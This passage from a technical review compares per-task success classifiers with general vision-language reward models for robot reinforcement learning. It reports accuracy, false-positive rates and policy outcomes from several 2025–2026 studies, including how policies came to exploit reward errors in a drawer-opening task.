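|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB insertion | 8 min | 20 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 6 min |
| Plug insertion | 8 min | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 8 min |
| Hang up a hanger | 33 min | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 min |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 min | 6 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 60 min |
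| Hang up a spoon | 35 min | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 70 min |
| Pull open a drawer with a hook | 45 min | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 45 min |

SERL and AutoSERL used the same kind of reward and the same underlying algorithm. SERL had more demonstrations but no help during practice. It scored zero partly because it was measured when AutoSERL finished, and longer training might have produced successes. The tasks were also easier than they look because the starting position never varied in these runs. With AutoSERL, a person still had to pick two recovery points on the recording and judge every attempt.

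### How often the classifier is wrong

HIL-SERL's classifiers were between 95% and 99% accurate on test images, but accuracy is a weak measure when most images are negatives. If the test set has the same mix as the training set, 1,000 negatives to 200 positives, a classifier that always predicted failure would be 83% accurate.

The accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish missed successes from false ones. At 97% accuracy, the classifier gets 36 of 1,200 images wrong, where 200 of the images show success and 1,000 show failure. If all 36 errors are missed successes, it overlooks 18% of the successes, which slows learning but doesn't mislead the policy. If all 36 are false successes, it rewards 3.6% of the failure images, and the policy may learn to reproduce those failures. Even a 1% false-positive rate would be serious over a whole attempt, because if errors were independent between images,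 63% of failed 100-step attempts would contain at least one false success.

Neither the HIL-SERL nor the PAKT experiments include a measured false-positive rate during training, which is the number a user would most want. The closest evidence comes from Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), who report in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* that a classifier with up to 95% precision on recorded images (up to 95% of the images it labelled as successes were correct) could still produce many false positives and false negatives once the robot was practising. They therefore kept retraining it on corrected labels. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns of the same gap between performance on recorded images and in practice.

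Luo and colleagues address this by recording extra images of the mistakes and adding them to the training set. In *PAKT*, the 2026 system with the 0.85 threshold, the operator collects the difficult cases before training starts. Each task has its own classifier, trained on about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images. The operator holds down a button while the task is complete, and deliberately records near misses, such as a part halfway in, a part seated on one side only, or a memory card touching the wrong slot.

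These classifiers stay frozen, which is surprising because a frozen classifier failed every trial on the real arm in 2019. Several differences could explain why they now work. The negatives in 2018 came from random movement, whereas the new ones come from a person working close to the goal. Demonstrations and corrections also keep the policy near the states in the classifier's training images. On the memory-card task, Luo and colleagues plotted the gripper's positions during training and found that they narrowed into a funnel around the demonstrated routes. Finally, a threshold removes small differences between low scores, which a policy could otherwise follow toward a false success. No experiment separates these explanations, and a robot practising without demonstrations or corrections would lose at least the benefit of staying near the training images.

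### When the light changes

Using a frozen classifier also assumes that the scene stays as it was during labelling. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the scene twice while a small, inexpensive arm learned to push a piece of candy, and twice while it learned to put away a medicine box. The operator pressed a button whenever the robot succeeded. The paper compared two classifiers with these button presses using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures. Guessing scores 50%.

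| Task | Frozen classifier, end of training | Classifier with continuing updates |
|---|---|---|
| Candy push | about 46% | about 96% |
| Medicine box | about 40% | about 91% |

By the end, the frozen classifier's accuracy was no better than chance. The updated classifier's accuracy dropped after each change of scene, to about 65% in one case, and then recovered.

The measure favours the updated classifier, because it trains on the same button presses that are used to score it. If the operator forgot to press the button after a real success, a classifier that recognised the success would be marked wrong. The images used for scoring could also overlap with the training images, and each curve comes from one run. Still, these problems are too small to explain a 50-point gap.

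The updating method resembles the 2019 method. Every image without a button press counts as a failure, and the classifier's own predictions are never used as positive labels, so a confident mistake can't reinforce itself. A new version replaces the old one only if it scores above 92% on images kept out of its training. The robot receives a reward only when the classifier's score exceeds 0.95 on two images in a row. If each image had an independent 1% chance of a false positive, this rule would cut the chance of a false success in a failed 100-step attempt from 63% to about 1%. But a gripper resting in a misleading position produces the same mistake on many images in a row, which the rule can't catch.

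Under moderately changed lighting, the complete EvoHIL system succeeded in 93% of candy trials and 73% of medicine-box trials, compared with 70% and 47% without the classifier updates. HIL-SERL succeeded in 20% and 15% under the same lighting, but this comparison doesn't test its classifier, because the finished policy also uses camera images and can fail in new light even if its reward was accurate. EvoHIL's policies had also trained on recordings that a separate program had altered to show different lighting, while HIL-SERL's had not.

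### Better controls, the same reward

The PAKT experiments kept the same reward and improved how the operator guides the robot. The operator pushes the arm by hand instead of using a SpaceMouse, and the software limits the movement to speeds and accelerations that the policy can reproduce. PAKT also has a new low-level controller that turns the policy's commands into motor torques. The researchers tested HIL-SERL, the new controller with a SpaceMouse, and the complete system on four insertion tasks, with 20 demonstrations each.

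| Task | Success: HIL-SERL / new controller / PAKT | Seconds per attempt | Amount of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | 100% / 100% / 100% | 3.9 / 2.3 / 2.2 | 6,276 / 2,690 / 980 |
| Memory card | 88% / 99% / 98% | 5.2 / 4.1 / 4.0 | 8,780 / 5,205 / 3,325 |
| Test fixture | 99% / 98% / 99% | 3.0 / 1.9 / 1.9 | 5,937 / 2,026 / 1,342 |
| Power busbar | 85% / 98% / 99% | 3.9 / 2.1 / 2.0 | 9,286 / 2,920 / 1,327 |

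The memory-card row is the average of five training runs, and the other rows are single runs. It is also a rare independent test of HIL-SERL, whose original policy succeeded in all 100 trials on this task but which averaged 88% in the new laboratory. The set-ups differed, notably in that the original policy received force readings and these policies did not, but a user should still expect a success rate below 100%.

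With the same kind of classifier and the same demonstration budget, the new controller alone made the robot 1.3 to 1.9 times faster. HIL-SERL was 1.8 times faster than imitation learning, so changing the controller can affect speed as much as changing the learning method. This makes speeds from different laboratories hard to compare.

Guiding the robot by hand cut the amount of correction by a further 34% to 64%. One operator, who knew which system was running, gave all the demonstrations and corrections, so the reduction may differ for other people.

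Most of the operator's time goes to supervision, which lasts as long as the training, 1.5 hours for HIL-SERL's memory card task. Recording 20 demonstrations took between two and a half and four minutes, and labelling takes perhaps five to ten. Zhao and colleagues shorten supervision by letting the policy depart from the operator's corrections in states where the operator's actions are inconsistent. Their method reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed, a saving of 18 minutes.

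A success classifier saves little work while somebody still has to watch the robot. The robot in the memory-card task made at least 320 attempts, but an operator who is already watching could press a button after each success. HIL-SERL used this method for Jenga, and the real-robot experiments in *SLOPE* also relied on an operator's judgement within a HIL-SERL set-up. The classifier is more useful when the operator stops watching or when one person supervises several robots.

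### Against a hand-written reward

Neither SERL nor any of its successors directly compares the classifier with a hand-written reward. The closest comparison is a table that sets SERL's circuit-board result beside earlier work on insertion. Two earlier systems used shaped rewards and no demonstrations. One reached 70% success after three hours, and the other reached between 78.5% and 100% after 40 minutes. SERL reached 100% in 20 minutes with a sparse reward and 20 demonstrations. But the circuit-board task was the one where SERL used a hand-written reward, so the table doesn't test the classifier. Luo and colleagues also note that the robots and parts differed too much for a direct comparison.

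In the HIL-SERL paper, Luo and colleagues argue that shaped rewards take too long to design for each task and are sometimes infeasible. This is plausible for a timing belt, which changes shape as the arms handle it. It is less plausible for PAKT's four tasks, in which the robot already holds the part when an attempt begins, as SERL's arm did with its circuit-board component.

SERL supports both hand-written and classifier rewards, so swapping one for the other on one of these tasks would need no new software. Inserting the memory card would be a good choice. Too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and a rule based only on the gripper's position could then count the attempt as a success with the card half out of its slot. The classifier uses images of the card, so it could detect this mistake if its negative examples included a tilted card.

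## Per-task classifiers against general vision-language reward models, 2025 to 2026

A success classifier trained on memory cards can't detect success with a timing belt, so a system like *PAKT* uses a new one for every task. Several groups have recently tried to replace these classifiers with a single large vision-language model. The user types an instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and the model estimates from camera video whether the robot has finished the task or how much progress it has made. The model needs no success examples for the new task because it has already learned roughly what drawers and cups look like.

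### From a question to a reward

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, built a reward from existing vision-language models without any further training. An earlier method, GVL, shows a model the frames of a video in shuffled order and asks it to write a completion percentage for each. With Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, those percentages followed the true order of the frames only weakly. TOPReward asks a true-or-false question instead, and reads the answer from the model's probabilities before it writes anything:

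1. Take the video from the start of the attempt to the current moment.
2. Add a sentence stating that the video shows a robot completing the task, with the user's instruction filled in, and ask whether that is true.
3. Run the model once. Its output is a probability for every possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word.
4. Take the probability of the token "True". The reward is its logarithm:

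r_t = log p(True | video up to step t, instruction)

5. Repeat for longer stretches of the video to get a curve over time.

If the probability is 0.02 while the arm reaches for a cup and 0.2 once the cup is in the box, the reward rises from −3.9 to −1.6. Singh and colleagues' 2019 reward is also the natural log of a probability, but that probability came from a network trained on 80 photographs of the task.

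Across 150 successful recordings, the average reward was −1.68, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.19. When the recordings were paired with an instruction from a different task, the average fell to −5.04, or about 0.006. The model does respond to the instruction, but a user can't assume that a finished task will get a probability above 0.5.

The rewards also depend heavily on the wording. Chen and colleagues chose "True" because its probability differed most between successful and failed attempts, so the design did use some labelled robot data. When they wrapped the question in the usual chat format, agreement between the rewards and the frame order dropped from 0.945 to 0.500, where 1 is perfect.

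### A model that has watched a million recordings

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, took the opposite approach, training a 4-billion-parameter version of the same open model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. Robometer estimates progress and the probability of success at every frame. In an expert recording, the progress target is the share of the video that has passed, so frame 4 of 8 gets 0.5. The success target is 1 at the last frame and 0 before it.

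Failed attempts have no obvious progress value, since a robot may get halfway and then drop the object. Robometer therefore also learns to pick which of two videos completes the task better, so it can train on a failure by comparing it with an expert's recording of the same task. The team created more examples of failure by playing parts of successful videos backwards. They also paired videos with instructions from other tasks and set the progress target to 0.

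With both methods, the user only has to type one sentence per task. Robometer's developers had to gather the million recordings, whereas TOPReward relies on whatever a general model has learned about robots.

### The test on 279 recordings

Chen and colleagues compared the two on 279 recorded attempts, 150 successful and 129 failed. They used the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation of successes from failures gives 1.

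| Method | Parameters | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 32 billion | 0.965 |
| TOPReward | 8 billion | 0.939 |
| Robometer | 4 billion | 0.930 |
| GVL | 8 billion | 0.728 |

The recordings form 19,350 pairs of one success and one failure. The larger TOPReward model ranks the failure above the success in about 680 of them, and Robometer does so in about 1,350. With so few recordings, the uncertainty in each area under the curve is between 0.01 and 0.02, so the gap between 0.939 and 0.930 could easily be due to chance. The gap between 0.965 and 0.930 is more likely to be real, but the larger TOPReward model is eight times Robometer's size.

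The score in this test also differs from the reward described above. It measures how much the balance between "True" and "False" shifts from the start of the video to the end, then adds the answer to a second question about the whole video. Both parts are rescaled using their average and spread over all 279 attempts, which a robot in training can't do because it hasn't made its later attempts yet. The test shows that the information is in the model, but the simple reward formula may not extract it as well.

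Liang and colleagues got the opposite ranking on their own recordings. They measured how well each method sorted failed, partly successful and successful attempts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Robometer scored 0.64 and TOPReward 0.13. For following the order of frames, they report 0.94 for Robometer and 0.40 for TOPReward. Chen and colleagues report 0.86 for Robometer and 0.94 for TOPReward on their recordings, so each method scored higher than the other on its own developers' test. The chat format is one possible cause, since TOPReward's 0.40 is close to the 0.500 it got with that format, but only a rerun could confirm this.

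### Weighting demonstrations

Chen and colleagues used TOPReward on a real arm to improve imitation, not for reinforcement learning. They collected 50 demonstrations, some of them flawed, for each of six tasks. Ordinary imitation copies every recorded step equally. Their version multiplies each step's training error by a weight:

w = min(exp(0.2 · change in reward), 2)

If the reward rises by 1 between two sampled moments, the weight is 1.22, and if it falls by 1, the weight is 0.82. Steps where the demonstrator fumbled therefore count somewhat less in training. Each policy had 10 trials per task, and each completed subtask earned a fraction of a point.

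| Task | Starting policy | Plain imitation | Weighted imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy car into a box | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Red cube onto green cube | 1.33 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Pen into a cup | 1.67 | 5.67 | 6.33 |
| Doll into a box | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Pick up a cube | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Cube into a cup | 4 | 6 | 9 |

The total over 60 trials rose from 28.7 points to 40.7. The evidence on any single task is weak, because a gap between 7 and 10 successes in ten trials would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. But the weighted policy was ahead on all six tasks, which would happen only about 3% of the time if the two methods were equally good, so the modest gain is probably real. A person still had to give 300 demonstrations, and the experiment did not test the obvious alternative of discarding the worst ones.

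### One drawer, four rewards

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that built HIL-SERL, comes closest to a full comparison. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm while the upper drawer stood partly open. Every run started from the same policy, which succeeded 23.0% of the time, and improved it with the same algorithm, so only the reward differed. Each run lasted 5,040 attempts, or about 1.5 million steps, which would take a real arm about 100 hours at 250 steps a minute.

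The per-task classifier learned from 384 attempts labelled as success or failure. The two hand-written rewards measure how far the drawer has opened as a fraction of 54 mm. One gives reward for each increase in opening as it happens, and the other gives reward for the total opening at the end.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.0% | 16.6% |
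| Robometer | 5 | 31.4% | 20.4% |
| Per-task classifier | 6 | 38.8% | 15.4% |
| Hand-written, paid at every step | 3 | 36.3% | 15.0% |
| Hand-written, paid at the end | 1 | 42.1% | 15.6% |

The classifier beat Robometer by about 7 points, more than the margin of error, and matched the hand-written reward given at every step. Luo and colleagues also trained on Robometer's score multiplied by the classifier's. This worked about as well as the classifier alone, which was trained on 384 labels, so adding the general model didn't help on this task.

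This result has limits. The classifier was trained on labelled failures as well as successes, and three quarters of its 384 attempts came from earlier rounds of policy training. Its training data therefore included the mistakes that trained policies make, unlike that of the frozen classifiers that failed in 2018. The simulator supplied the labels, though a person could have produced them in about half an hour at five seconds each. Neither hand-written reward is strictly sparse, because both give some reward for a half-open drawer. The starting policy had already been trained with Robometer's reward, which may have left Robometer less to improve.

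To avoid that last problem, a second experiment started from a policy with no such history and compared Robometer with the hand-written reward given at the end. Success rose by 10.2 points with Robometer and 13.9 with the hand-written reward, a difference that could be due to chance. Wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9 points with Robometer and 1.6 with the hand-written reward. The team then tested three policies per reward on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each reward. The Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for the hand-written reward policies. The hardware trials didn't include the per-task classifier.

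### Training on real robots

The real-robot studies compare fewer rewards at a time. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 45,000 scored examples to score each finished attempt from 1 to 5. Most robot recordings show successes, so the team created failures by changing the instruction paired with a video or cutting the video short. They then fine-tuned an existing policy on a real arm for 6,000 steps with each reward and tested it in 20 trials.

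| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| A person judges each attempt | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robotics | 10% | 45% |

An attempt lasted at most 70 steps, so the person judged at least 86 attempts per task, which takes about seven minutes at five seconds each. RoboReward removed the need for this judging, but its success rate was 25 percentage points lower on one task and 10 lower on the other. With 20 trials and one run each, even the larger gap could be chance.

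A simulated test in the same paper suggests why the mistakes matter so much. Lee and colleagues trained models to output either a graded progress mark or a yes or no, and used each as the reward on three tasks. The graded marks worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward. The learned yes-or-no reward did much worse, even though the true reward was also yes-or-no, so the sparse format wasn't the problem. A likely reason is that a wrong "yes" gives a failure the full reward, while a graded mark that is one level off does less damage.

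Liang and colleagues used Robometer to raise a general-purpose policy's success on a real arm from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less, over 10,000 steps. With RoboReward, the policy reached 55%, and RoboReward often gave its highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object. On a two-stage task, the policy reached 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. These experiments did not include a hand-written reward or a per-task classifier for comparison. In a separate simulation, a policy trained with a version of Robometer learned two tasks with a quarter to a half of the experience needed with a sparse reward, but that version had been trained on recordings from the same simulator.

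In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to put a lid on a pot, with a vision-language model judging each attempt. With the plain instruction, the policy ended up much weaker than one trained on a hand-written success rule. After the team had a second model rewrite the instruction, using ten labelled demonstrations as a test, the policy matched the one trained on the hand-written rule. The results are averages over three runs.

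*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports similar gains, with success on four real-world tasks rising from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts.

All of these robots started with either demonstrations or a policy that already worked some of the time. General reward models do much worse without either. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, policies trained from scratch on 12 Meta-World tasks with rewards from Robometer, RoboReward and similar models did well mainly on easy tasks such as closing a door. These models may therefore be good at refining a skill but poor at teaching a new one, which is what the graded classifiers and auxiliary tasks of earlier work did best.

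### Why a good judge can be a bad teacher

A recorded test set has a fixed mix of attempts, but a policy in training produces more of the attempts that score well, as the 2018 policies did with their frozen classifiers.

The drawer experiment shows this in numbers. On attempts by the second starting policy, Robometer's area under the ROC curve was 0.850, which looks respectable. But 352 of the 424 failures were feeble attempts that opened nothing much, and Robometer told those from successes with an area of 0.914. Against the 72 failures that opened the wrong drawer, the area was 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure is a weighted average:

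0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

The feeble attempts make up 83% of the failures and hide the problem. Training then makes the rare kind common. Luo and colleagues use a standard result for policies that must stay close to their starting point:

new share ∝ old share × e^(reward / β)

A smaller β lets training change the policy more. Before training, 17% of attempts succeeded, with an average reward of 0.64, and 14% opened the wrong drawer, with an average of 0.61. The other 69% averaged about 0.18. If every attempt earned exactly its group's average and β were 0.5, successes would grow to 30% and wrong-drawer failures to 23%. The real runs ended at about 27% and 25%. Robometer scored successes slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, but the failures still increased because both groups scored far above the attempts they replaced.

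Success rose throughout, so an engineer watching only the success rate would have seen nothing wrong. Robometer's training recipe ends an attempt once the model's predicted probability of success passes 0.6. In one set of drawer attempts, this rule was triggered by 89% of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of the successes.

Gumbsch and colleagues saw a more extreme case in a simulated nut-assembly task, where the vision-language model's reward rose during training while true success stayed at zero. On another task, the model marked 26.1% of unfinished clips as successes, often when the gripper had only picked the object up. With a rewritten instruction, the model marked no unfinished test clips as successes but missed 31.2% of the real successes, and the policy learned better. This supports tolerating missed successes to avoid false ones. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*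 (2026) also argues for high precision.

By contrast, Lee and colleagues compared reward models of varying accuracy on three simulated tasks and found that accuracy on held-out recordings correlated strongly with the final policy's performance (r = 0.83). The findings are compatible, because most of the models they compared differed widely in accuracy, and a much less accurate reward model trains a much worse policy. Among models that are already fairly accurate, the policy's performance depends on how they score the particular mistakes it can make, which an average over recordings can hide. Developers still release models based only on their accuracy on recordings. *RoboJev* (2026), an open model for judging robot success, was released without a test in policy training.

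### Delay and cost

A per-task classifier is a small network that can score every camera image as it arrives. A general model has billions of parameters, and TOPReward reruns such a model on a longer video for each new point on its curve. Gumbsch et al. and Lee et al. avoided most of this computation by having the model judge each attempt only once, at the end. The robot then gets no feedback during the attempt, including the partial credit that made the 2019 classifier useful.

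*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* does not ask its judge about attempts that never come close to looking finished. Training for 300,000 simulated steps still took 6.6 hours, including 3.1 spent generating reference videos, compared with 5.2 hours for RoboReward. Each call to GPT-5.5 costs money and adds a delay, but using a cheaper open 8-billion-parameter model as the judge produced far worse policies.

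### The work that remains

With a general model, nobody has to label images for each new task, press a button after each attempt, write a reward or install sensors to measure it. Liang and colleagues' robot needed a person only to put the objects back between attempts.

Demonstrations are harder to remove. The policies that general models improved had already been trained on large collections of demonstrations, and TOPReward's imitation experiments needed 50 more per task. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* replaced the operator's button press on three real tasks, but the operator still had to correct the robot during training, though less often as the policy improved.

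Success examples have also been used in a new way, as input to a vision-language model. In the same work, the model was 42% accurate at judging whether a faucet was closed when given only the current image, and 100% accurate when also given the starting image and a picture of the finished task. A video generator trained on three to five expert videos of the task made that picture. A photograph might have worked as well, at least when the scene stays the same.

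The reward still has to be checked. Luo and colleagues propose running the starting policy 120 to 512 times before training and having a person mark each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. The reward is unsafe if wrong-object failures score above the attempts they would replace. The check's predictions matched the outcomes in all nine of their studies, although they made two of the predictions after training. At five seconds each, marking 120 attempts takes about ten minutes, compared with five minutes to collect images for a HIL-SERL classifier.
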